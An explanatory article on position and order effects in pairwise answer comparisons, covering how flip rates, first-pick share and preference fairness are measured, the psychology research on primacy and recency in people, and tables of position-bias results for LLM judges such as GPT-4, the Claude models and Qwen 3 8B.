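# Position and Presentation-Order Effects in Pairwise Answer Comparisons

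## What is a position effect, and how is it measured?

Position bias occurs when an option's position affects whether it is chosen, independent of its content. It is a practical problem in pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and says which is better or declares a tie. The rater may be a person or a model judge, a language model prompted to compare or score answers in a person's place. One answer has to come first, and the order can change the verdict.

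Chatbot developers rely on pairwise comparisons because open-ended questions have no answer key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons from people in two ways. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put one question to two unnamed models and voted for the better reply. They cast about 30,000 votes in the first month. Human votes are slow and expensive to gather, so the researchers gave the same task to GPT-4 and other models.

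People have since used model judges to rank the outputs of models, fill public leaderboards and train reward models, whose scores are used to train other models (Yagubyan, 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*). Social scientists also compare texts in pairs. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, re-ran seven political science studies. In one, the judge received the names of two European parties and chose the more right-wing one, and a statistical model turned the verdicts into a scale.

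Zheng and colleagues give a clear example of order deciding the outcome. They had GPT-4 compare two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and the other from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 chose it as the more detailed and cited its advice on dress code and language. When the researchers swapped the answers without changing their wording, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's as the more detailed and cited its advice on titles and eye contact. Each answer does contain the points GPT-4 cited from it, so a reader who saw only one of the explanations would have had little reason to doubt it.

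The answer shown first won both times in that example, which is called primacy. Recency is a lean towards the answer shown last. In either case, reversing the order changes the winner, which is called an order flip. The flip rate is the share of pairs with an order flip, and position consistency is the share without one. The first-pick share is the share of all verdicts that went to the answer shown first. When a rater judges every pair in both orders, each answer appears first exactly once, so a rater with no net lean towards either position has a first-pick share of 50%.

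Without a swap or a random order, the first-pick share can't show a position effect, because the better answers may have come first more often. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that the standard program for loading RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing judges, puts every preferred answer first. A judge that always picked the first answer, without reading, would match every label. The researchers randomized the order of each pair instead.

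Order flips are hard to observe cleanly in human raters, because a person who sees the same two answers again in reverse order may remember their first verdict. Randomizing the order across many raters still gives a first-pick share, but not a flip rate.

### One hundred pairs, both orders

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders, with no ties allowed. In 60 pairs, the same answer wins both times. In 30 pairs, the judge each time picks whichever answer is shown first, and in the remaining 10, whichever is shown second.

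The flip rate is 40%, since 30 + 10 pairs changed winner. For the first-pick share, count verdicts, of which there are 200. Each of the 60 stable pairs contributes one win for first place and one for second. The 30 primacy pairs contribute two first-place wins each, and the 10 recency pairs none. That makes 60 + 60 = 120 first-place wins out of 200, or 60%. In general, with P primacy flips and R recency flips among n pairs:

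first-pick share = 1/2 + (P − R) / 2n

The lean above 50% is half the difference between the rates of the two kinds of flip, so it can never exceed half the total flip rate. Here the difference is 20 points, which makes the lean 10 points.

Now suppose the 40 flips split evenly, with 20 favoring the first position and 20 favoring the second. The flip rate is still 40%, but the first-pick share is exactly 50%. Someone who checked only the first-pick share would see no net lean and miss that the winner depends on the order in four pairs out of ten.

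If a judge's verdict flips, meaning that the winner changes when the answers swap places, a single verdict is no evidence of which answer is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared the verdicts of four model judges with the reference labels of JudgeBench, a benchmark that marks answers for correctness. In the original order, the judges matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs that did not flip and 47–51% of the pairs that did. When one answer is correct and the verdict flips, any judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy over both orders is 50%. The first range is more informative because it shows that the judges were still wrong on 31–40% of the pairs with stable verdicts.

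### Three formulas

Much of the later literature takes its measures from *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which tested 15 model judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software-development benchmark. The paper defines three scores.

The first is repetition stability. The judge receives the identical prompt several times, and the score is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, averaged over prompts:

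RS = (1/N) × Σ (count of the most common verdict for prompt j / number of runs of prompt j)

Here N is the number of prompts. The score measures noise, but it is high even for a judge that chooses at random. With three runs and two options, such a judge picks the same option in every run a quarter of the time (score 1) and splits two to one otherwise (score 2/3), for an average of 0.75. Any two of the three runs disagree at a rate of 2 × (1 − RS), so a repetition stability of 0.85 means that two identical requests get different answers 30% of the time.

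Position consistency is the second score, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders:

PC = (number of pairs with the same winner in both orders) / n

Position consistency is one minus the flip rate, or 0.60 in the example. It measures the size of the problem but not its direction or cause.

The third score, preference fairness, is for direction. Two older measures existed. One divides the counts of primacy and recency flips by the number of all pairs, and Shi and colleagues thought it too sensitive to the size of the dataset. The other divides them by the number of flips only, which treats a judge with three primacy flips and one recency flip in a thousand pairs exactly like the judge with 30 and 10 in a hundred. Their own score multiplies the two together:

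PF (raw) = (recency flips × their share of all flips) − (primacy flips × their share of all flips)

They then rescale the result to run from −1, if every pair flipped towards the first answer, to +1, if every pair flipped towards the second. In the example, the result is 10 × 0.25 − 30 × 0.75 = −20, which rescales to −0.20.

The raw score, (R² − P²) / (R + P), simplifies to R − P. Preference fairness (PF) for two answers is therefore (R − P) / n, where R and P are the two counts of the older measure that the score was meant to replace. Without ties, PF carries the same information as the first-pick share, which equals 1/2 − PF/2. In both measures, flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the judge with 20 flips each way gets a PF of 0, which means fair on this scale.

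### Noise and bias

This does not yet show that position causes the flips. A judge that ignores both answers and tosses a coin is equally likely to pick the first or the second answer in each order. That gives four equally likely combinations of picks, and the winner changes in two of them. The judge's flip rate is therefore 50%, higher than the rate in the earlier example, even though position does not affect its choices.

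What separates the two is repeat stability, how often a judge gives the same verdict when the identical prompt, in the same order, runs again. A little algebra shows how to use it. For a pair of answers X and Y, let p be the probability that the judge picks X when X stands first, and q the probability that it picks X when X stands second. Position makes no difference to this pair if p = q. Assume that separate runs are independent. Then:

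- the chance of an order flip is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p);
- the chance that two runs in the same order disagree is 2p(1 − p) with X first and 2q(1 − q) with X second.

The flip chance minus the average of the two same-order figures is (p − q)². This excess of flips over ordinary disagreement is zero when position has no effect and positive when it has an effect in either direction. For the coin-tosser, both figures are 50%, so the excess is zero. The lean in the first-pick share is the average of (p − q)/2 over the pairs, so pairs with primacy and pairs with recency can cancel out. The 20–20 judge therefore can't be called biased until its flips are compared with its disagreements on same-order repeats.

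Repeats are less necessary for the judge whose 40 flips split 30–10. Noise alone produces equal numbers of primacy and recency flips on average, and 40 fair coin tosses split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about once in 450 tries. The lopsided split is therefore evidence of position bias even without repeats, but repeats are still needed to estimate how many of the 40 flips the order caused.

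Suppose a judge picks the same winner 98% of the time when it gets the same request twice, and swapping the order of the answers changes the winner in 10% of pairs. The judge's inconsistency on identical requests then accounts for 2 points of the flip rate, and the order accounts for the other 8, even if the judge picks the first answer exactly 50% of the time.

Shi and colleagues' evidence is stronger for some judges than for others. They ran three repeats at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's choice of words fairly random. Consistency scores across repeats were generally above 0.85, and they conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not due to chance. Their strongest judges score 0.95 or above, which means repeats disagree at most 10% of the time, and the conclusion looks sound for any of these judges that flips much more often than that. At a score of 0.85, repeats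 in the same order disagree 30% of the time, which could account for a 30% flip rate without any position effect.

Papers use "flip rate" to mean different things. Yagubyan reports a mean flip rate of 13.6% for two small OpenAI models on 29 questions, where the term means the share of 50 repeated runs that departed from the majority verdict. The paper describes the runs as identical, but its procedure randomized the order of the answers on every run. The 13.6% may therefore include both noise and order effects, and because the average cannot separate them, it is not comparable to a flip rate from swapped pairs.

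A judge can be consistent and still be biased. One that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time it saw the same prompt, so its repeat stability would be perfect, but its flip rate and first-pick share would both be 100%. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this in two of the judges they tested. They call it the "consistency-bias paradox" and define it as test-retest reliability above 0.95 together with a position bias above 0.10. The stronger case was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, which had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192 on MT-Bench.

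The reliability figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 0 on it, compared with 0.75 on repetition stability. The runs used temperature 0, which suppresses most randomness and makes high alpha values easier to reach. The position bias is the absolute distance between the first answer's win share and one half, so it is at most 0.5 and does not show whether the judge favours the first answer or the last.

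"Paradox" is a strong word for this, since testing for position bias requires changing the order of the answers, and a repeatability test keeps it the same. Norman and colleagues describe bias and agreement as mathematically orthogonal. That overstates their independence, because a judge with the maximum position bias always picks the same position, so its choices can't vary between repeats. Their practical point still holds, though. A validation report that gives only test-retest figures would rank Qwen 3 8B at the top of the judges tested for consistency without measuring its position bias.

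The same paper gives Qwen 3 8B a flip rate of 0.189 on MT-Bench, which is too low for a lean of 0.192. As the 100 pairs showed, a lean cannot exceed half the flip rate, so that lean would require a flip rate of at least 0.384. The two figures therefore cannot have been calculated on the same basis, possibly because the verdicts on MT-Bench included ties.

### What ties do to the numbers

Suppose the judge of the 100 pairs may declare a tie. The 60 stable pairs don't change. Of the 30 pairs where the judge picked the first answer both times, 12 become ties in both orders, 10 become a tie in one order and stay a first pick in the other, and 8 don't change. Of the 10 pairs where the judge picked the second answer both times, 6 become ties in both orders, 2 become a tie in one order and stay a second pick in the other, and 2 don't change. The measures are then as follows.

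| Measure | No tie option | With tie option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate, counting only a reversed winner | 40% | 10% |
| Flip rate, counting any change of verdict | 40% | 22% |
| Flip rate, leaving out pairs with any tie | 40% | 14% |
| First-pick share of all verdicts | 60% | 43% |
| First-pick share, leaving out ties | 60% | 57% |
| First-pick share, a tie as half a pick | 60% | 55% |
| Preference fairness | −0.20 | −0.14 |

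The 43% is the most misleading entry. The judge still leans towards the first answer, but so many verdicts are ties that the first answer wins less than half of all verdicts. Comparing 43% with 50% would therefore wrongly suggest a recency effect. If bias is measured as the absolute distance from 50%, a judge with no lean but many ties will also appear biased.

Shi and colleagues count any change of verdict as a flip. Two ties are consistent, but picking the answer shown first in one order and declaring a tie in the other is a primacy flip, with the same weight as picking the answer shown first in both orders. This is why preference fairness in the last row is no longer twice the lean. The rule is defensible, since a tie that becomes a win has changed with the order, but it produces a higher flip rate than a rule that counts only reversals. Norman and colleagues also define the flip rate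 by a change of verdict, while *Will the Judge Flip?* defines a flip as a change in which answer the judge prefers.

Allowing ties also changes the results expected from guessing. A judge that picks at random among first, second and tie changes its verdict in two thirds of pairs, compared with one half when ties aren't allowed, but it switches from one answer to the other in only two ninths. Its repetition stability over three runs averages 0.63, compared with 0.75 without ties.

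Measured agreement with human raters also depends on how a study treats ties and inconsistent pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 66% of first-turn votes when they included ties and counted inconsistent pairs as ties. When they included only non-tie votes, agreement was 85%, but the number of votes fell from 1,343 to 859, and the agreement expected from guessing rose from 33% to 50%.

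Replies that contain no usable verdict cause a similar problem. In Shi and colleagues' data, one judge failed to give a valid verdict in 96% of DevBench cases but still has a position consistency of 0.92, a score they rightly mark as invalid. Their main text says the judges could declare a tie on DevBench but not on MT-Bench, while their appendix says the reverse. Until this is resolved, a difference between their results on the two benchmarks could come from the tasks or from the tie option.

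## When do people favour the first option, and when the last?

Psychologists have reported both primacy and recency in people for about a century. In 1925, Frederick Lund gave college students a document arguing one side of a controversial issue and then a document arguing the other. Whichever side they read first had more influence. In 1950, Cromwell published the opposite result. Researchers have since proposed different explanations, based on how much time passes, whether people read or listen, how carefully they choose, and whether the options are good or bad.

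Most of the experiments below showed each person only one order, so they can reveal a lean but not a flip rate.

### Memory and delay

In a 1959 experiment, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell varied the time between two opposing arguments and the time before people judged them. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, a textbook chapter, they edited the transcript of a court case about a defective vaporizer into two long blocks, one for each side. When people received the blocks back to back and judged immediately, order made no difference. When they received the blocks back to back but judged a week later, the side presented first did better. When they received the blocks a week apart and judged immediately after the second, the side presented last did better.

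We can reproduce this pattern by assuming only that people forget quickly at first and more slowly later, and that the first message starts with a small advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first message starts at a strength of 1.1 and the second at 1.0, and that a message has 90% of its strength left after the time it takes to read another one, and 40% after a week.

- Both messages together, judged at once: 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 against 1.0, so there is almost no difference.
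- Both together, judged a week later: 0.44 against 0.40, which is primacy.
- A week between them, judged at once: 0.44 against 1.0, which is strong recency.

Forgetting explains the recency well, and people in Miller and Campbell's experiment did remember much more of the later side when a week separated the two sides. Forgetting doesn't explain the primacy, because the head start of 0.1 is simply assumed. Memory is also a questionable cause more generally, because research on persuasion has found surprisingly little support for the idea that people are persuaded by what they remember of a message.

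### Updating a belief

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model of 1992 needs no forgetting. In this model, a person holds a degree of belief in some claim and adjusts it after each new item of evidence. For tasks in which each item counts for or against the claim, the formula is:

S(k) = S(k−1) + w(k) × s(k)

Here S(k) is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(k) is the value of the item as evidence, from −1 to +1. The weight w(k) depends on the belief the person already holds:

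- for evidence against the claim, w(k) = α × S(k−1);
- for evidence in favour, w(k) = β × (1 − S(k−1)).

The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, represent the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence respectively. The weights produce a contrast effect, in which negative information lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive information raises a strong belief less (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

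To apply the model to a pairwise comparison, let the claim be "X is better than Y". Both answers are good, so reading X gives evidence of +0.4 and reading Y gives −0.4. The rater starts undecided at 0.5, and α and β are both 1.

- X first: the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, then falls to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42.
- Y first: the belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30, then rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58.

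The rater leans towards whichever answer came last. The gap of 0.16 between the two orders equals αβ times the product of the two evidence strengths (0.4 × 0.4), so it does not depend on the starting belief. Halving both strengths would reduce the gap to a quarter of its size.

If all the evidence points the same way, order has no effect. Each favourable item multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − S, by a fixed factor, and the product is the same in any order.

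Experiments have supported the main predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested them between groups and within the same people. Inconsistent evidence produced recency, more so when the items differed more in value, as the product rule implies. Recency remained even after training meant to help participants understand the task.

Giving more weight to later evidence can also favour the first answer. If X and Y are both poor, reading X provides evidence against X, and reading Y provides evidence for X. With the same numbers, reading X first lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.30, and reading Y then raises it to 0.58. The rater leans towards the first answer because the second answer's faults come later and so weigh more.

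This assumes that people update after each item. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes the model for that case, in which people estimate a probability after every piece of information. For a single judgment at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy if the items were few and simple, because people would anchor on the first item and adjust for the rest in one step. If the items were complex, they expected people to update along the way, which would again produce recency. Comparing two long answers is closer to the complex case.

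### Comparing the second option with the first

A third approach is to examine which features people compare. Houston, Sherman and Baker (1989) studied unique features and the direction of comparison. In *Order effects in sequentially judged options due to the direction of comparison*, Bruine de Bruin and Keren (2003) applied the idea to options that people judge one after another.

When people reach the second option, they take its features one at a time and check whether the first option has them too. Shared features cancel out, while features unique to the second option stand out and count in full. Features unique to the first option get less weight because nothing in the second option prompts people to look for them.

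Suppose answers X and Y both give the correct steps for repairing a bicycle tyre. Only X warns about sharp debris left in the tyre, and only Y explains how to find a slow leak. Each extra is worth 3 points, but the rater gives half weight to the unique features of the answer read first. If X comes first, it gets 1.5 points and Y gets 3, so Y wins. If Y comes first, X wins. If each answer instead has a unique mistake worth −3 points, the answer read second loses 3 points and the answer read first loses only 1.5, so the first one wins.

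Hodges and Hollenstein, in *Direction of Comparison in Typicality Judgments*, found this reversal in a different kind of judgment. Students compared how typical two people were of a group, using film stars in one study (82 participants) and fraternity members in the other (153). They rated the second person as more atypical when the two people's unique features were atypical, and as more typical when those features were typical. The two people had been rated equally typical in other ratings, where each was judged alone, so the comparison itself must have produced the difference.

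The wording of a question can also set the direction of comparison. "Is tennis more exciting than soccer?" invites people to start from tennis and check it against soccer. *Asking comparative questions*, which reports four studies with 118 students and 617 other adults, found that the direction a question suggests can substantially change how people respond. A rater asked "Is the second answer better than the first?" may therefore judge differently from one asked the reverse, even if both see the answers in the same positions. The effect depends on people comparing in a set direction, and placing an answer on the left or right does not seem to be enough by itself to produce it.

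The effect of direction also becomes weaker when people think about their reasons. Hodges's *Reasons for the Referent* reports two studies in which students compared candidates for student government and college courses. Some pairs shared good features and had unique bad ones, while others shared bad features and had unique good ones. Asking students to list reasons about the options before rating them reduced the effect.

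### Reading and listening

Survey researchers noticed early on that reordering a question's options can change the results. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed that whether people favour the first or last option depends on whether they read or hear the options.

People tend to favour the first options when they read a list and the last when they hear it. A reader starts at the top, so the early options set the standard for judging the later ones. The early options also get more thought, because thoughts about them interfere with considering the later ones. Much of this extra thought goes into finding reasons to choose an option, so the early ones benefit. A listener has less time to think about the early options because the interviewer goes on to the next. The longest pause usually comes after the last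 option, so it gets the most thought.

The effort people put into choosing also affects which option they favour. Krosnick and Alwin borrowed Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable choice instead of searching for the best one. Someone who goes down a written list and stops at the first acceptable option will favour the early ones.

Their data came from the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American survey conducted by interview. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities of a child and asked for the three most desirable. Of the people with complete answers, 905 saw the standard order and 446 the reverse. These are some of the results:

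| Quality | Place on the card, standard / reversed | Chosen, standard order | Chosen, reversed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good manners | 1st / 13th | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Honest | 3rd / 11th | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Considerate | 11th / 3rd | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Good student | 13th / 1st | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh when it moved to the bottom of the card. Honesty lost 17 points but was still the most popular choice in both groups.

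The preference was generally stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, as satisficing would predict. People were not assigned to the two orders entirely at random, and the standard-order group was better educated. Krosnick and Alwin think this probably reduced the measured effect.

When the same people then chose the three least important qualities, order had almost no effect. By then, the list was shorter and they knew it better. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered, but if familiarity helps, order should also have less effect on a rater who reads both answers twice.

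Everyone in the experiment read the options from a card, so it supports only half of the theory and leaves untested the prediction that listeners favour the last option. Krosnick and Alwin also point out that many earlier experiments had found no order effect, and that primacy was more common with long lists. A pairwise comparison has only two options, even when each answer is several pages long.

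*Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and self-report, explains that an option gains from early placement in a written list if it elicits supporting thoughts. If closer attention turns up objections instead, the extra thought should count against the option. For written answers, extra thought about the first answer should therefore help it when both answers are good and hurt it when both are poor, which is the reverse of what direction of comparison predicts.

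### Direct choices between options

Choice experiments are closer to pairwise comparison, because people have to pick one option. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) asked 142 people in Ontario to taste two, three, four or five samples of wine and name their favourite at the end. The tasters believed the samples were different wines of one grape variety, but each person drank the same wine every time, so differences between the samples could not explain a preference for any position.

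When people chose between two wine samples, about 70% chose the first. The reported test statistic corresponds to 22 of 32 people, a group small enough that the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 82%. With four or five samples, people also chose the last wine more often than the ones just before it.

Mantonakis and colleagues explain both results with a running contest. The taster keeps a current favourite and compares each new wine with it, and the new wine has a 30% chance of winning. The chances of being the final choice are then:

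- two wines: 70% and 30%;
- three wines: 49%, 21% and 30%;
- four wines: 34%, 15%, 21% and 30%.

In the model, the first wine starts as the favourite but must win every later comparison to stay the favourite, while the last wine has to win only one. A long sequence can therefore show both primacy and recency without any change in how people choose. With only two options, the model predicts primacy alone. The model fits the data almost perfectly once the researchers give later favourites a growing advantage, but they chose this addition after seeing the same data, so the close fit is weak support for the model.

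Mantonakis and colleagues also split the tasters by their knowledge of wine. The knowledgeable group showed stronger primacy than the other tasters with two or three wines, and showed recency in the longer sequences. These subgroup figures should be treated with caution. For the 13 knowledgeable people who tasted two wines, the paper reports a chi-square of 4.17, which no split of 13 people can produce. A split of 10 to 3 gives 3.77, and 11 to 2 gives 6.23.

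In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) proposed a different distinction, between quick and deliberate choices. In one of their three experiments, an experimenter offered 207 people at a Boston railway station two similar pieces of bubble gum, placing one on a clipboard and then the other. Of those told to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those told to think about it.

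The evidence that thinking removes the effect is weaker than it looks. The reported significance test covers 113 people, apparently the fast group, which would leave 94 in the slow group. With 94 people, a result of 51% is compatible with a true share of about 41% to 61%. If deliberation made no difference, the 11-point difference between the groups would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Carney and Banaji tested each group separately, which does not establish that the groups differ.

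Their other two experiments mainly used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair a name or face with words such as "best" or "worst". In one, 123 people saw pairs of salespeople and teams, each for 30 seconds. They associated whichever came first more readily with "better" (effect size r = 0.38), but their stated preferences favoured neither position.

The other experiment used photographs of two convicted criminals. The 31 participants more readily associated the criminal shown first with being worthy of parole (r = 0.36). This goes against the idea that being first makes a good option look better and a bad one worse. The participants' stated preferences leaned the same way, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. A rater's verdict is a stated preference, so the association test is only indirect evidence of how order affects verdicts.

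Carney and Banaji count six earlier reports on how order affects adults' preferences and describe the results as inconsistent, with primacy in some and recency or no effect in others. In the wine study, the knowledgeable tasters leaned more towards the first wine when there were only two or three. These results do not support Carney and Banaji's presentation of the study as a case in which expert knowledge overrides order.

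Deliberation cannot fully explain the pattern either. The tasters had about 25 seconds for each wine and were under no pressure to choose quickly, but most of those with two samples still picked the first. One difference is that the wines were identical, while the two gums were familiar brands, so people who already had a favourite could choose by brand rather than by order.

### Two long texts side by side

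Unlike most of these participants, a rater who compares two long answers on a screen can see both texts throughout, judges them soon after reading, and can go back to check a detail. The table shows what each explanation predicts for such a rater. Applying the explanations to pairs of good answers and pairs of poor answers is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments used material like this.

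| Explanation | What it depends on | Does it fit this rater? | Two good answers | Two poor answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory and delay | Time between the texts or before the verdict | Hardly, since both texts stay in view | No lean | No lean |
| Belief updating | Adjusting an opinion after each text | Yes, if the rater reads straight through | Last | First |
| Direction of comparison | Checking the second text against the first | Yes, until the rater checks the other way too | Last | First |
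| More thought for early written options | Attention that declines while reading | Yes, especially with long texts | First | Last |
| Satisficing | Stopping at an acceptable option | Only if the rater makes little effort | First | No prediction if neither is acceptable |
| Automatic preference | A snap choice | Poorly, if the rater takes time | First | First |

The influences conflict most when a rater reads two good answers once, from start to finish. Belief updating and direction of comparison favour the last answer, while declining attention favours the first. None of the experiments shows which influence is stronger for long texts. The case for primacy is stronger when the rater is hurried, because satisficing and automatic preference both favour the first answer if both answers are acceptable.

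Looking back should weaken most of these effects, because it refreshes the rater's memory and lets them check each answer for features the other lacks. But a rater who could look back, yet skims the second answer and never returns to the first, is in much the same position as one who saw the answers one after the other.

Going back also makes position a less reliable indicator of reading order. Suppose raters choose the answer they read first 60% of the time, and one in five starts with the answer on the right. The left answer then wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time. The measured preference for the left answer falls from 10 points above 50% to 6, even though reading order affects the raters just as much.

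Mixing good and poor pairs can hide the effect completely. If 58% of raters pick the second answer when both are good and 58% pick the first when both are poor, then in a set with equal numbers of each, raters pick the first answer exactly 50% of the time. Analysing the good and poor pairs separately would reveal the two leans and help decide between the explanations. A lean towards the second answer in good pairs and the first in poor pairs would support belief updating or direction of comparison. The opposite pattern would support declining attention, and a lean towards the first in both would fit automatic preference.

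Such a test needs far more people than the choice experiments had. Detecting a 55% first-pick share with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it if it exists) takes about 780 independent verdicts for each kind of pair.

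## Which way do model judges lean, and how much does it depend on the model?

Studies of model judges, like studies of people, have found both primacy and recency. The effect is easier to measure in models because a model can judge the same pair in both orders without its first verdict affecting the second. The first tests of model judges, in 2023, mostly found a lean towards the first answer. In later tests, models differed in which position they favoured, and several changed direction when the material changed.

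### The first measurements

Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, which gave them 80 pairs of very similar answers. There was no reason to expect either answer in a pair to be better on average. Three models then judged every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
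| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

GPT-4's percentages correspond to favouring the first answer in 24 pairs and the second in 4. A set of 28 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about once in 5,500 tries, so noise is a poor explanation even for GPT-4, the least biased of the three models.

Claude-v1's preference for the first answer came partly from the names in the prompt, which called the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When the researchers renamed the assistants, the share of pairs in which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75% to 11.2%, and the share in which it favoured the second rose from zero to 28.7%. GPT-4's results barely changed, so its lean looks like a response to position.

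Zheng and colleagues concluded that most model judges favour the first position. They also warned that the test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. When the two answers were identical, the judges always declared a tie. The bias therefore appeared when the answers differed slightly.

### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues used answers that differed more. On MT-Bench, their judges compared the answers of 30 models with those of a fixed baseline, Vicuna-13B, in 2,400 pairs. On DevBench, the baseline was human work and there were 1,120 pairs. In the table, a positive preference fairness score means the judge leaned towards the second answer, and a negative score means it leaned towards the first.

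| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Flip rate, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 18% | +0.02 | 17% | −0.13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 25% | +0.02 | 21% | +0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | −0.12 | 20% | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30% | +0.06 | 24% | −0.02 |
| o1-mini | 24% | −0.04 | 16% | −0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | +0.01 | 24% | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 30% | +0.22 | 31% | +0.29 |
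| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41% | +0.32 | 29% | +0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | +0.18 | 77% | +0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | +0.23 | 16% | +0.03 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | +0.30 | 34% | −0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33% | +0.07 | invalid | invalid |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | −0.05 | 11% | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23% | +0.10 | 21% | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | −0.03 | 53% | +0.25 |

On MT-Bench, 11 of the 15 judges leaned towards the second answer, the opposite of what the 2023 test would suggest. On DevBench, 8 of the 14 judges with valid results also leaned that way.

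Preference fairness is the difference between the rates of the two kinds of flip, and the flip rate is their sum, so we can calculate the rate of each kind. Claude 3 Haiku flipped towards the second answer in about 76% of DevBench pairs and towards the first in about 1%. All four Claude models leaned towards the second answer on both benchmarks, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost even on MT-Bench.

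The judges that changed direction between the benchmarks were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4's flips were nearly balanced on MT-Bench, at about 10% of pairs towards the second answer and 8% towards the first. On DevBench, 2% were towards the second and 15% towards the first. Shi and colleagues also give GPT-3.5-Turbo as an example of a reversal, but its DevBench score of −0.02 is a surplus of only about 22 flips out of 269, which could easily be due to chance.

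This comparison can't establish whether the task caused these reversals. One benchmark covers general conversation and the other software development, but the baseline, the competing models and apparently the tie option also changed.

GPT-4's lean also depends on the answers being compared, even when the questions stay the same. On MT-Bench questions, it favoured the first answer six times as often as the second when Zheng and colleagues paired two answers from one model, but showed almost no lean when Shi and colleagues paired answers from different models. The two studies may also have used different versions of GPT-4, which could explain part of the difference.

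The flip rates in the table include ordinary noise, and the amount varies by judge. GPT-4o and o1-mini both flipped on 24% of MT-Bench pairs. GPT-4o had a repetition stability of 1.00, so it almost never changed its verdict on an identical request, and order must account for nearly all of its flips. o1-mini scored 0.90, so two identical requests got different verdicts about 20% of the time, which leaves only about 4 points for order. This estimate is rough because the repeats covered a small sample of the pairs, but order clearly explains more of GPT-4o's flips than o1-mini's.

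Shi and colleagues also gave four judges lists of three answers, and GPT-4o's fairness score went from −0.12 with two answers to +0.18 with three. This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks, because for lists they counted a preference for either the second or the third position as recency. A judge that chose at random would pick the second or third answer two thirds of the time, so it would get a positive score without favouring late answers.

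### Models from 2025 and 2026

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges in March and April 2026. Net lean on MT-Bench, or how far the first-pick share is from one half, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table lists 13 of the judges, with flip rates from a separate set of runs on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Its last column refers to built-in reasoning, the text some models generate before they answer.

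| Judge | Net lean, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Built-in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not tested | not tested | up to 128 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | off |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% | off |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% | off |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | not suppressed |
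| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | up to 128 tokens |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | off |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | none to switch off |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | off |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% | off |
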